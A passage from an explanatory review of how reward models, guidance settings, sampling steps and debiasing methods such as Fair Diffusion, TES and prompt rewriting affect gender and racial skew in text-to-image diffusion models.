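Here ∅ is an empty caption and *γ* sets how strongly the weights differ. The caption-free estimate mostly reflects common subjects, so its error is larger on rare subjects, which therefore get more weight. The method needs no list of groups, but it may also give extra weight to pictures that are hard to predict for other reasons, such as a cluttered background. The team tested it on combinations of concepts, not on the shares of men and women.

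These results support the claim that imbalance makes images of rare groups worse, but they give much weaker evidence that the training objective alone makes a generator draw those groups less often than they appear in its data.

### Fine-tuning on images chosen for beauty

Fine-tuning shifts each group's share of a generator's output towards its share of the new images, and filtering those images by aesthetic score can change the shares. For example, if women are 30% of the doctors pictured and the filter keeps 6% of the pictures of women but 4% of those of men, women make up 39% of the selected pictures. The LAION aesthetics predictor may also raise women's share, since strict cut-offs increased the frequency of captions that mention women. Taylor and colleagues also found that captions mentioning Hindus and Christians were more likely to pass a cut-off of 6.5, and captions mentioning Jews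 or Muslims were less likely to. They audited the filter, not a generator fine-tuned on the images it selected, so the size of the effect on generated images is unknown.

Filtering could also increase the share of women while reducing the variety among them. If the filter mostly keeps studio portraits of young women, a generator fine-tuned on the filtered images may produce more images of women but fewer of older women.

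Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.1 with 1.4 is a partial test of aesthetic fine-tuning, which took place between the two versions. Girrbach and colleagues compared both with LAION-400M and found that the share of women generated for each word correlated about equally well with the share in the data. The fine-tuning probably didn't change much about which words produced mostly women, but a correlation can't detect a rise or fall that affects every word equally. A better test would be to fine-tune two copies of one generator for the same number of steps, one on the selected images and the other on random images from the same pool.

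### How reward models learn from human choices

A reward model learns from comparisons between images. For Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train the reward model PickScore, users of a web app typed prompts and clicked the image they preferred. For HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPS, annotators ranked images by quality and by how well they matched the prompt. Annotators for ImageReward rated each image for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images.

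Training usually assumes that the probability of choosing image A over image B depends on the difference between their scores *r*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Suppose people choose the picture of a man in 60% of pairs where the pictures are otherwise equally good. The reward model then fits their choices best if it scores pictures of men 0.41 higher, even if the instructions never mentioned gender.

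Developers use these scores to filter training images, pick the best of several outputs, compare systems and tune generators. Tuning often maximises the average score minus a penalty of strength *β* for departing from the original generator. In theory, this multiplies each image's original probability by exp(*r*/*β*), up to a common factor, where *r* is the image's score. If the original generator drew men and women equally often and images of men scored 0.41 higher, tuning would produce 60% men with *β* = 1, 84% with *β* = 0.25 and 98% with *β* = 0.1. With a weak penalty, a mild preference among annotators could therefore become an almost complete skew in the images.

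### Optimising pictures against each score

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to a picture when a program raises its score. They kept three fast generators frozen, including SDXL-Turbo, and changed only the starting noise *ε*, searching for

*ε** = argmax *R*(*G*(*ε*, prompt), prompt)

where *G* is the generator and *R* the reward model. The program makes an image, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, applies it and repeats.

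To study race, they first searched for noise that made the generator draw, say, an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised that noise and labelled the person's race and gender before and after. They chose the labels by comparing CLIP's embedding of each picture with average embeddings of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. With HPS, 89.2% of non-White people became White, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP used as a score. People who started out White nearly always stayed White. The optimisation also turned more than 39% of the women into men with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

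Some changes might exist more in CLIP's embeddings than in what a person would see, because CLIP supplied the labels and PickScore and HPS were both fine-tuned from CLIP. This can't easily explain the result for ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, a different model. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead of raising it, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. This is evidence against another possible objection, that the starting noise was unusual because these generators rarely draw an Asian woman for a neutral prompt, and that almost any change might therefore return the picture to the default.

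The prompts used to test for sexualised images stated the person's race and gender, for example by asking for a Black woman holding a phone. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images a classifier flagged as unsafe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of all the scores, and with the generator PixArt-α the flagged share rose by 25 points.

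They also scored existing sets of images in which the people differed mainly in race and gender. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named occupations. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that are mostly male in US labour statistics, and women's faces for mostly female ones. However, men also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, while women did not score higher for mostly male ones. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "dishonest".

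Xu, who audited PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor, argues that such scorers respond to fidelity, not demographics. Differences in fidelity could explain part of the racial rankings, since the matched pictures also differed in details such as earrings and backgrounds. But they don't explain the gender gaps between occupations well, because the same faces scored differently when only the job in the prompt changed. Changing "mechanic" to "nurse" in the prompt doesn't alter the fidelity of the picture being scored.

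This study optimised noise and did not retrain any generator. Its 89.2% figure measures how strongly a score can influence a single picture. It doesn't predict that a generator tuned with HPS would draw White people 89.2% of the time, because tuning has to improve pictures for many prompts with one set of weights, often with a penalty for changing the model too much.

### Attractive faces in scores and leaderboards

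Human judgements of quality depend partly on who is in the picture. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which should be similar in fidelity, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

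Public leaderboards such as LMArena rank generators by pairwise votes of this kind. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Attractive generated faces scored about 124 Elo points higher than less attractive real ones, enough to win about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 Elo points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller, at 10 points on a 100-point scale instead of 34. A developer could therefore raise a generator's rank by making faces prettier without improving the images.

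The team then edited 40 attributes in 100 photographs, one at a time, and measured how each edit affected the scores. "Attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. ImageReward's correlation was 0.30. CLIP and the LAION predictor, which did not learn from pairwise human preferences, showed no such pattern. Edited pictures can contain artefacts, so the team also scored real photographs with HPSv3 and found a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness.

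Unlike Abdel Magid and colleagues, they also tuned generators. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 for three epochs with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and a face generator with PickScore. Average attractiveness rose in both, and the faces became noticeably younger and more often female. The program that measured attractiveness was trained on CelebA labels. If the labelers mostly called young women attractive, the rise in attractiveness and the shift towards young women are partly the same finding.

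Optimising for a preference score can override the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α's pictures had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of noise optimisation with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87.

### From preference data to tuned generators

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces bias through the whole process, from human choices to a tuned video generator. The study used reward models that developers also use for images.

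They began with pairs in which people had chosen between a picture of a man and one of a woman. In HPDv2, people preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities, such as baking or reading. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the woman for 11 of 18, a split that could easily be due to chance. They then generated images of men and women doing the same activities and had each reward model score the images against a prompt that didn't specify gender. Finally, they tuned copies of one video generator with different reward models and generated videos for prompts such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies".

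| Reward model used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women (standard deviations) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to score men higher | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to score women higher | −0.74 | 65% |

The percentages are the team's published gender scores converted into shares. In every row, the change is in the same direction as the reward model's gap. HPSv2.1 and PickScore shifted the videos towards women, as they did the faces in Mannering and colleagues' experiment.

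The last two rows give the clearest evidence of cause. Cai and colleagues trained both reward models on the same 2.94 million pairs of men and women but reversed which gender was preferred, and the tuned generators were 33 points apart. The direction of a reward model's gap predicts the effect of tuning much better than its size does. HPSv2.1 had a gap of only −0.10 but reduced the share of men more than the reward model with a gap of −0.74, so tuning must also have changed the videos through other features that these scores reward.

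Results for released products are less consistent. The video generator T2V-Turbo was tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, yet the share of men in its output was 92%, compared with 88% for the generator it was based on. The other two reward models may have cancelled the effect of HPSv2.1. When a developer combines several reward models, the result can't be predicted from an audit of just one.

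The ethnic mix changed less. Cai and colleagues report that HPSv2.1 made the share of White people more balanced, but their published scores seem to compare each group's share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared. If the scores are converted back into shares on that basis, White people made up about 89% of the people in the original videos for prompts that said only "a person". After tuning, they made up about 87% with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. If that reading is right, HPSv2.1 slightly increased the imbalance.

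Tuning also made each person's appearance more consistent. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos that kept the same gender label in every frame rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Viewers would probably see this as better quality, so scores on a quality test could improve while the skew gets worse.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen distribution

Training can also correct a skew if its objective includes each group's share of the images. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) built such an objective for Stable Diffusion v1.5 in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. It works on a batch of images from the same prompt.

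Suppose the generator produces ten pictures of doctors, the target is equal shares of women and men, and a classifier estimates the probability that each picture shows a woman. Two pictures clearly show women and eight show men. The program draws ten random labels from the target distribution, which might give four "woman" labels and six "man" labels, and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change. The four pictures that the classifier rates most likely to show a woman therefore get the "woman" labels. Over all possible draws, the third-ranked picture gets a "woman" label 95% of the time, the fourth 83% and the fifth 62%.

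Each picture *x*ᵢ then receives its most likely label *y*ᵢ as a target, with that percentage as its confidence *c*ᵢ. Pictures below a confidence threshold *C* have no effect on the loss:

*L*_align = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[*c*ᵢ ≥ *C*] · CE(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *h*(*x*ᵢ) is the classifier's estimate, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the estimate disagrees with the target. With a threshold of 80%, training would push the third and fourth pictures towards women, leave the fifth and sixth alone, and keep the rest as they are. Training then repeats this with new batches.

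Without further terms, the generator could satisfy the classifier and ruin the picture. Shen and colleagues therefore add two penalties:

*L* = *L*_align + *λ*_img · *L*_img + *λ*_face · *L*_face

*L*_img penalizes differences between each picture and the one an unchanged copy of the generator makes from the same noise. This penalty is weaker for pictures that need to change, and weakest in the face area. *L*_face keeps generated faces close to real ones.

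Learning from a finished image also requires tracing its error back through every denoising step. The exact calculation multiplies the effects of successive steps, so its values explode for the early, noisy steps, and in a test, training with it brought no improvement after 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues instead count only each step's direct effect on the image and weight all steps equally.

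They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested 50 others, scoring gender bias as the difference between the shares of men and women. Correcting gender and race together reduced this score from 0.67 to 0.16, or from about an 84–16 split to 58–42. With 60 images per prompt, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance. The images matched their prompts as well as before. In the same comparison, Chuang and colleagues' projection raised the gender score to 0.98, and Gandikota and colleagues' cross-attention edit reduced it only to 0.59.

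Correcting some attributes changed others. A version corrected only for race had a gender score of 0.74, slightly worse than the original. Correcting gender and race reduced the share of people aged about 40 or more from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a target of 25% for this group brought the share to 24.8%. The team set this target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the generator could have met it by producing young White women and old Black men.

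Shen and colleagues got their main results by fine-tuning the text encoder. Fine-tuning the denoising network reduced the measured gender bias about as well, but it sometimes damaged skin texture or produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people saw as the other. A developer should therefore check the result with human judges and, as Shen and colleagues did, with a different classifier.

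### Rewards for a group of images

An ordinary reward model scores one picture at a time, so it can't penalize a set of pictures in which nine out of ten doctors are men. Each of those pictures may deserve a high score. Shen and colleagues' loss avoids this problem because it depends on the whole batch.

The same idea works for tuning methods that need only a score for each picture. Let the reward for a group be *R* = −|share of women − target|. Each picture can then receive credit for the difference it makes:

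*r*ᵢ = *R*(all pictures) − *R*(all pictures except *i*)

If eight pictures show men, two show women and the target is 50%, each picture of a woman receives +0.089 and each picture of a man −0.022, so tuning makes women more likely. With five of each, every picture receives the same +0.056, and tuning no longer favors either gender. By contrast, a reward model trained to score women higher, like the one in Cai and colleagues' experiment, keeps favoring women after the shares are equal. It would also worsen the skew for nurses and any other job already shown mostly as female.

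Small groups give a noisy signal, since even a perfectly balanced generator produces exactly five men and five women in only about a quarter of batches of ten. Shen and colleagues considered a fixed target of half men and half women for each batch, but sampled labels at random instead because a fixed split demands more balance than chance would produce. Larger groups reduce the noise but require more images for each update. The reward for shares also needs to be combined with one for quality, because five badly drawn men and five badly drawn women would get a perfect score for shares.

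### Changing the instructions and auditing the scores

Developers can also reduce the bias before it reaches the reward model by asking annotators to judge fidelity. Mannering and colleagues asked some participants to rank faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Attractiveness influenced both groups' rankings, but it influenced the fidelity rankings less (*p* = 0.028). Of the five preference models in the study, ImageReward's scores depend least on attractiveness. Its annotators also had instructions that stressed fidelity, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to the instructions alone.

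Annotator instructions that reduce one bias may do little to reduce another. ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness, yet it turned 76.1% of non-White people White in Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment. Annotators who focus on fidelity can still be choosing among images that mostly show White people, or can judge familiar kinds of faces as more realistic.

An existing reward model can be corrected afterwards. Mannering and colleagues adjust each score *S* using the predicted attractiveness *A* of the face:

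*Ŝ* = *S* + *β*₀ · *A* + *β*₁

They choose *β*₀ and *β*₁ so that the new score carries as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. After calibration on 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion v3.5, the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness on another 9,000 images fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They didn't tune a generator with the corrected scores, so we don't yet know whether its faces would stay more varied. A single adjustment of this kind would not work for gender, because the gap between men and women changes with the occupation in the prompt.

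Before using a reward model, a developer can use it to score matched pictures of men and women, and of different ethnic groups, against the same neutral prompts. The test should cover each occupation separately and include real photographs as well as generated images. It takes far less computation than tuning a generator. Developers need to repeat it for every version of the reward model, since HPSv2.0 scored men higher than women in Cai and colleagues' test, while HPSv2.1 scored women slightly higher.

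## How generation settings change the skew

The user or the program chooses the guidance scale, the number of steps and the noise added between steps, and these settings can change the share of male doctors in the generated images even after training is finished. Researchers have studied the guidance scale most, and a short calculation predicts its effect in a simple case.

### How guidance works

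Without guidance, a diffusion model's images often match the prompt too loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the remedy that nearly all large diffusion systems now use. They trained a network on labelled images but blanked out the label at random, in 10% or 20% of cases, so that it learned to denoise both with and without a description. During generation, the network makes two noise estimates at every step, one with the prompt *c* and one with an empty prompt ∅. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

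*ε̃* = *ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*) + *w* · [*ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − *ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, ∅)]

Setting *w* to 0 turns guidance off. Many programs show users 1 + *w* as the guidance scale, so Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 means *w* = 6.5.

Guidance makes images clearer but less varied. In a test on small pictures of animals and objects, raising the guidance strength, *w*, from 0 to 4 increased a score for recognisable images from 54 to 260. The distance between the generated and real images, compared as whole collections, fell from 1.8 at *w* = 0 to a minimum of 1.55 at *w* = 0.1, but reached 26.2 at *w* = 4. Ho and Salimans warned that losing variety could do harm where the data already under-represent something.

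### A worked example

Suppose that both noise estimates were perfect and that guidance acted directly on finished images. The system would then generate an image *x* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*x* | *c*)¹⁺ʷ / *p*(*x*)ʷ

where *p*(*x* | *c*) is the image's probability given the prompt and *p*(*x*) its probability without one. Because of the division by *p*(*x*), guidance favours what is distinctive about a prompt, which may differ from what is common.

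Now treat men and women as two separate groups. Without guidance, 70% of the images for "doctor" show men, compared with 50% of the images generated without a prompt. With *w* = 1, men get a weight of 0.7² / 0.5 = 0.98 and women 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.18, so the share of men is 0.98 / 1.16 = 84.5%. The result depends heavily on the share without a prompt:

| Men without a prompt | Men for "doctor", no guidance | *w* = 1 | *w* = 6.5 |
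|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 57.6% | 6.6% |

In the first row, Stable Diffusion's default setting would leave almost no women. In the second, men are as common among doctors as in the model's other images, so guidance doesn't change their share. In the third, most doctors are men, but men are less common among doctors than in the model's other images. Strong guidance exaggerates that difference and makes men a small minority.

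The calculation assumes that "doctor" narrows down the pictures of men as much as those of women. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of the second row. If the signal that guidance amplifies is distributed the same way over images of men and images of women, the target distribution keeps the same gender ratio at every guidance scale. They also observed that guidance amplifies a skew less when the gender shares with and without the prompt are similar.

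*How I Met Your Bias* gives an example of guidance working against a majority. It describes a network trained on handwritten digits, where 90% of each digit's images had one particular background colour. For nines the colour was grey, which lies in the middle of the range of colours. Very strong guidance removed the grey background from the nines but made pure colours, such as the red behind the zeros, even more common.

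Guidance alone cannot explain both reversals in Seshadri and colleagues' study, where women went from 30% of surgeons in the data to 83% in the images, and from 65% of supervisors to 18%. If the unguided model matched its data, the formula would require women to be less than 30% of the images generated without a prompt to explain the surgeons, but more than 65% to explain the supervisors, and one model can't satisfy both conditions.

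### How the less common kinds of image disappear

Real guidance does not follow the formula exactly. Ho and Salimans point out that the estimates come from an imperfect network, and that the difference between them need not correspond to any consistent set of probabilities. The program also applies guidance to noisy intermediate pictures rather than reweighting finished ones. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) cite several theoretical papers which show that guided sampling doesn't produce the distribution in the formula, and call the belief that it does a popular misconception. The 99.8% therefore illustrates the direction and possible size of the effect, but is not a forecast for any real system.

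In experiments on one-dimensional data, Zhao and Schwing found that guidance pushes samples away from the region where two classes are hard to tell apart. The same effect could skew images of people, though their experiments did not test this. If a model tends to confuse female doctors with nurses, pictures of female doctors would lie near the border between doctors and nurses, and guidance for "doctor" would steer away from them.

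In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) explain how guidance suppresses less common kinds of image. They analysed a simplified model in which the images for one prompt form several clusters of different sizes. For "doctor", these might be a large cluster of men and a small one of women.

At first, noise hides nearly everything, and the network's estimate reflects only the average of the clusters, which lies closer to the men. Guidance pulls the emerging picture towards that average faster than usual, and towards a point beyond it. As the noise clears, each picture moves into one cluster or the other. Jin, Shi and Gu prove that stronger guidance does not eliminate the region from which pictures end up in the smaller cluster. But by this time, few pictures are still in that region. In the last stage, guidance pulls the pictures within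 each cluster closer together, so even the remaining women look more alike.

The theory predicts that strong guidance reduces variety most when it is applied early. To test this, the team generated pictures for "a view of a bathroom that is clean" with strong and weak early guidance. The strong setting gave mostly cool-toned rooms with large windows, and the weak one gave more varied layouts and colours. The team didn't count men and women in any images. Its mathematics also treats images generated without a prompt as a single cluster, so it leaves out the unprompted gender share that mattered so much in the table.

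### The number of steps and the added noise

*How I Met Your Bias* tested whether changing only the generation settings can make a model's images less or more skewed than its training data. The team trained small models on data with a known skew, including the coloured digits and a set of faces in which 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. They then varied the settings without changing the trained models.

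Stronger guidance increased the skew. The models were less skewed than their data with weak guidance and few steps, but more skewed with strong guidance. More steps also increased the skew when the program added fresh noise during generation. In one experiment with digits, changing only the number of steps raised the share with the typical colour from 46% to 74%, although the digits looked about equally good.

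Adding more noise also increased the skew, although the team had expected random detours to lead to rarer images. Their explanation is that most routes from noise to image end at a typical picture, so a random jump from one route to another usually lands on one of those. The noise mattered only in the middle of the process. Before that, the background colour was still undecided, and afterwards it was fixed. In an appendix, they nevertheless suggest that noise in the early stages could help reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

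The team also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. The majority gender's share rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. This 3.8-point rise reduced the other gender from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. With at least 673 usable images per setting, chance accounts for less than 1 point either way. An image-quality score levelled off early while the skew kept growing, so a user who chose more steps than necessary would get more skew and no better pictures.

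The team did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training images, so the lawyer result is not evidence of amplification. In the small models, the number of steps mattered only if the program added noise, but here the share of men in the generated images changed without added noise. Developers cannot rely on fewer steps to reduce a skew, because Khilar found that a coarse sampler made another model's imbalance worse.

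### Why a skew needs its settings beside it

The same network can produce 94.9% or 98.7% depending on the generation settings, so neither figure describes the network alone. *How I Met Your Bias* suggests treating the result with a very large number of steps as the distribution the model has learned, since this comes closest to solving the denoising equations exactly. That convention is reasonable for comparing networks, but for a product, the settings people use matter more.

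If two audits report different shares of men but don't report their generation settings, readers can't tell whether the guidance scale or the model caused the difference, and retraining might be the wrong response. A developer who reports that fine-tuning reduced a skew also needs to have measured it with the same settings before and after.

A correction that works at one generation setting may not hold at others. Kim and colleagues found that changing the guidance scale moved the gender shares of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for fairness away from their target. Developers usually train and test such methods at a single scale, but users can often choose their own.

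Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore judge a model by its worst result over a list of scales:

worst gap = max over *w* of |share at *w* − target share|

They generate *N* images at each of *K* scales, reusing the same starting noise, and place this margin around the worst gap:

margin = √( ln(2*K*/*α*) / 2*N* )

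where *α* is the accepted chance of error. With five scales, 1,000 images at each and *α* = 5%, the margin is about 5 points. If the worst gap is 14 points and the tolerance is 10, the true gap could be anywhere from 9 to 19 points, and the audit is inconclusive. The model fails only if the whole range lies above the tolerance and passes only if the whole range lies within it.

Five thousand images is a lot to generate for one prompt, so Rahman and colleagues train a small network to predict the shares from simplified records of the denoising process. The network needs separate training data for each prompt, so it suits an auditor testing many scales on a few prompts better than one testing hundreds of occupations.

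### Varying the guidance or moving the empty prompt

The simplest correction follows from the stage-by-stage account. Jin, Shi and Gu start with weak guidance, strengthen it until the middle of the process and then weaken it again. They compared this schedule with constant guidance at the same average strength or setting, using only ten network evaluations per image:

| Guidance setting (1 + *w*) | Schedule | Variety (higher is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) | Distance from real images (lower is better) |
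|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Constant | 1.07 | 0.89 | 28.3 |
| 3 | Varied | 1.09 | 0.86 | 27.9 |
| 9 | Constant | 1.08 | 0.22 | 39.0 |
| 9 | Varied | 1.22 | 0.93 | 30.3 |

The varied schedule improved all three measures at the strong setting without extra computation per image, but made little difference at the weak setting. With 20 evaluations instead of ten, the gain in variety at the strong setting shrank to 0.03. ImageReward has its own biases, so a higher score doesn't show that the images are fairer. The variety measure covers layouts and colours as well as people, and the schedule's effect on the share of women among doctors has not been measured.

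Kim and colleagues act on the demographic effect directly. Their method, StayFair, leaves the user's prompt alone and moves the embedding *E* of the empty prompt along the gender direction:

*E*′(∅) = *E*(∅) + *α* · (*E*(male) − *E*(female)) / ‖*E*(male) − *E*(female)‖

Here *α* sets how far the empty prompt moves. In the worked example, a suitable *α* would raise the share of men in images generated without a prompt from 50% to about 70%, which turns the first row of the table into the second. To find this value, the program generates images at the lowest and highest guidance scales and adjusts *α* until the two sets have similar shares. A quicker version looks up a value after generating only a few images.

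StayFair would keep the doctors at 70% men rather than bring them to 50%, so it works best on top of a model that already meets its target at one scale. When Kim and colleagues combined it with either a fine-tuned model or Gandikota and colleagues' cross-attention edit, the worst skew across scales fell while the average stayed about the same. They report that shares stayed stable and image quality did not drop on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2.

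### Looking for rarer images

Some methods deliberately sample images that the model would rarely produce. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, mention versions that use a classifier, the model's own estimates or a modified noise schedule. But an image can be rare for reasons unrelated to gender, such as showing a doctor on horseback, so these methods could produce stranger pictures of male doctors instead of more pictures of female doctors.

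Lee and colleagues themselves look for variety within a batch. They optimise the starting noise, as in the experiments that pushed images towards a high reward score, but with a different goal. From each noisy start, the network makes a rough one-step prediction of the final image. The program puts the similarities between these predictions into a table *S* and changes the noise to increase

log det(*S* + *δI*)

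where *δI* is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. With two images of similarity *s*, the determinant of *S* is 1 − *s*². It is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.96 for a similarity of 0.2, so the program gains by making the images less alike. A second term keeps each prediction close to where it started, to protect image quality.

In a test on artificial data, 80% of the points belonged to eight inner clusters and 20% to eight outer ones. Ordinary guidance produced points only in the inner clusters, while the optimised noise produced points in all 16. The method also made batches from three versions of Stable Diffusion more varied. However, it does not target gender or race, and could meet its objective by changing only clothes and backgrounds.

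### Steering towards target shares

Fair Diffusion, the method that Friedrich and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets the shares explicitly. It adds a third term to the guidance formula:

*ε̃* = *ε̂*(∅) + (1 + *w*) · [*ε̂*(*c*) − *ε̂*(∅)] + *γ*

The term *γ* pushes the image towards one description and away from another. For each image, the program chooses at random between "towards female person, away from male person" and the reverse. The odds match the intended split, such as 50–50 or 70–30. The program can use a lookup table to find which prompts need the correction, so users don't have to change their wording.

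Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They grouped the occupations by whether they were mostly female or mostly male in LAION. With Fair Diffusion, the median share of women in each group came within 4 percentage points of 50%. The images usually kept the same overall composition.

The medians don't show that some occupations remained well off target. "Dishwasher" was difficult because the word also names a machine. Other wordings of the instructions worked less well, and instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results. The method also needs one extra network estimate per added description at every step.

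Fair Diffusion did much worse in a later comparison. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) reports a gender skew of 0.79 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Fair Diffusion and 0.73 without it, where 0 means equal shares. Racial skew fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. The comparison covered six professions and used the portrait wording from LightFair's tests, whereas Friedrich and colleagues had asked for a photo of the face. Because Fair Diffusion is so sensitive to wording, this difference may explain part of the disagreement.

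Kim, Kim and Baik's own method, Text Embedding Steering (TES), checks the picture while it is forming. The program first makes a quick preview from each starting noise and ranks the previews by how male or female CLIP judges them to be. It assigns the more male-looking half to men and the other half to women, so that as few pictures as possible have to change. Then, from about 10% to 50% of the way through denoising, it repeatedly estimates the finished image and adjusts the prompt's embedding to reduce

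*L* = *λ*₁ · *L*_attribute + *λ*₂ · [1 − similarity(image, prompt)] + *λ*₃ · ‖Δ*e*‖²

The first term is large when CLIP classifies the image as the wrong gender, the second when the image no longer matches the profession, and the third when the change Δ*e* to the embedding is too large. The timing is a compromise, because very early estimates are too noisy for CLIP to classify and late changes affect only details.

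On Stable Diffusion 2.1, TES reduced gender skew from 0.85 to 0.26 and racial skew from 0.63 to 0.15, both further than LightFair's corrected encoder did. FairFace, a separate face-analysis program, supplied the labels, so the improvement does not simply reflect CLIP's own classifications. The prompt-match score rose slightly with the gender correction, from 29.90 to 30.08, and fell to 29.49 with the racial one. This score needs the same caution as LightFair's.

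In tests with a second prompt wording, gender skew also fell, from 0.73 to 0.19. However, the baseline figures given there for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are identical to those given elsewhere for version 1.5, which suggests the two models were mixed up.

TES needs no retraining, but it greatly increases the time and memory needed for each image. On one graphics card, the time per image rose from 3.19 to 37.29 seconds and peak memory from 3.59 to 9.87 gigabytes. A set of 600 images would take more than six hours instead of about half an hour. The ranking also requires a batch of starting points, so a service that makes one picture per request would have to draw each target at random. The extra time may be acceptable for a small set of illustrations, but for a service with millions of requests, a one-time correction to the encoder would take much less computation.

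## Prompt rewriting in finished products

TES takes more than half a minute per image because it steers the image during generation. A product can instead change the prompt before the image model receives it. Many products already use a language model to expand short prompts, so adding "female" or "male" to "a photo of a doctor" takes almost no extra time. The image model stays the same, so anyone who uses it without prompt rewriting will still see the original skew.

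### How a few added words change the shares

Suppose an image model draws women for 15% of plain "doctor" prompts. A rewriter changes a fraction *n* of these prompts, adding "female" to a fraction *f* of the ones it changes and "male" to the others. The image model draws a woman for "female doctor" with probability *k*_w and a man for "male doctor" with probability *k*_m. The share of women is then

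*n* · [*f* · *k*_w + (1 − *f*) · (1 − *k*_m)] + (1 − *n*) · 0.15

If the rewriter changes every prompt, adds "female" and "male" equally often, and the image model always follows these words, women make up 50% of the images. If the rewriter leaves one prompt in five unchanged and the image model draws a man for 5% of the "female doctor" prompts, women make up 41%. The operator could bring this back to 50% by using "female" in about 62% of the rewritten prompts.

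Prompt rewriting needs no access to the model's weights and produces text that people can read and check, unlike the gender vectors that Sambandham and Schön added to embeddings.

### What the rule has to decide

The rewriter has to recognise which prompts are neutral, and checking whether a prompt states race or gender is not enough. "The founding fathers" states neither but refers to particular white men, and "Kate" implies a gender without stating it. An earlier message in the same chat may already have settled what a character looks like, so a rewriter that uses only the latest request could change the character's ethnicity from one picture to the next.

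The developer also has to choose which attributes to vary and a reference distribution for each. The rules companies have described mainly cover gender and race, which leaves age and disability at the image model's default. A language model told to choose evenly may still favour some groups, so having ordinary code draw the attribute at random and pass it on is safer. OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3 checked whether the system changed the right prompts and which races and genders it added.

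A rewriting rule can wrongly vary people whose attributes are set by the context, as in a historical scene, or fail to vary them when the prompt leaves those attributes open. Reducing one error can make the other more common, so a provider needs to test for both. In 2025 OpenAI did so by adding test prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected no variation. The people in the images had the expected attributes 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with 4o image generation. If a user explicitly asks for a historically inaccurate picture, OpenAI expects the model to draw it.

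### OpenAI's changes since 2022

OpenAI's July 2022 post *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes an early example, a technique that made images reflect "the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving race or gender. Matching that population would make about half of the firefighters women, far more than in the actual job. In an internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. If this compares percentages of users, at most about 8% said so without it, but the percentage with it could be almost anything. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked.

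It was more open about DALL·E 3. In an early trial, the people in users' images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned the instructions that ChatGPT followed when it rewrote prompts, so that it would describe more varied people when the user had left them open. OpenAI also tried sending the result through a second language model, and scored how well each version followed its guidelines:

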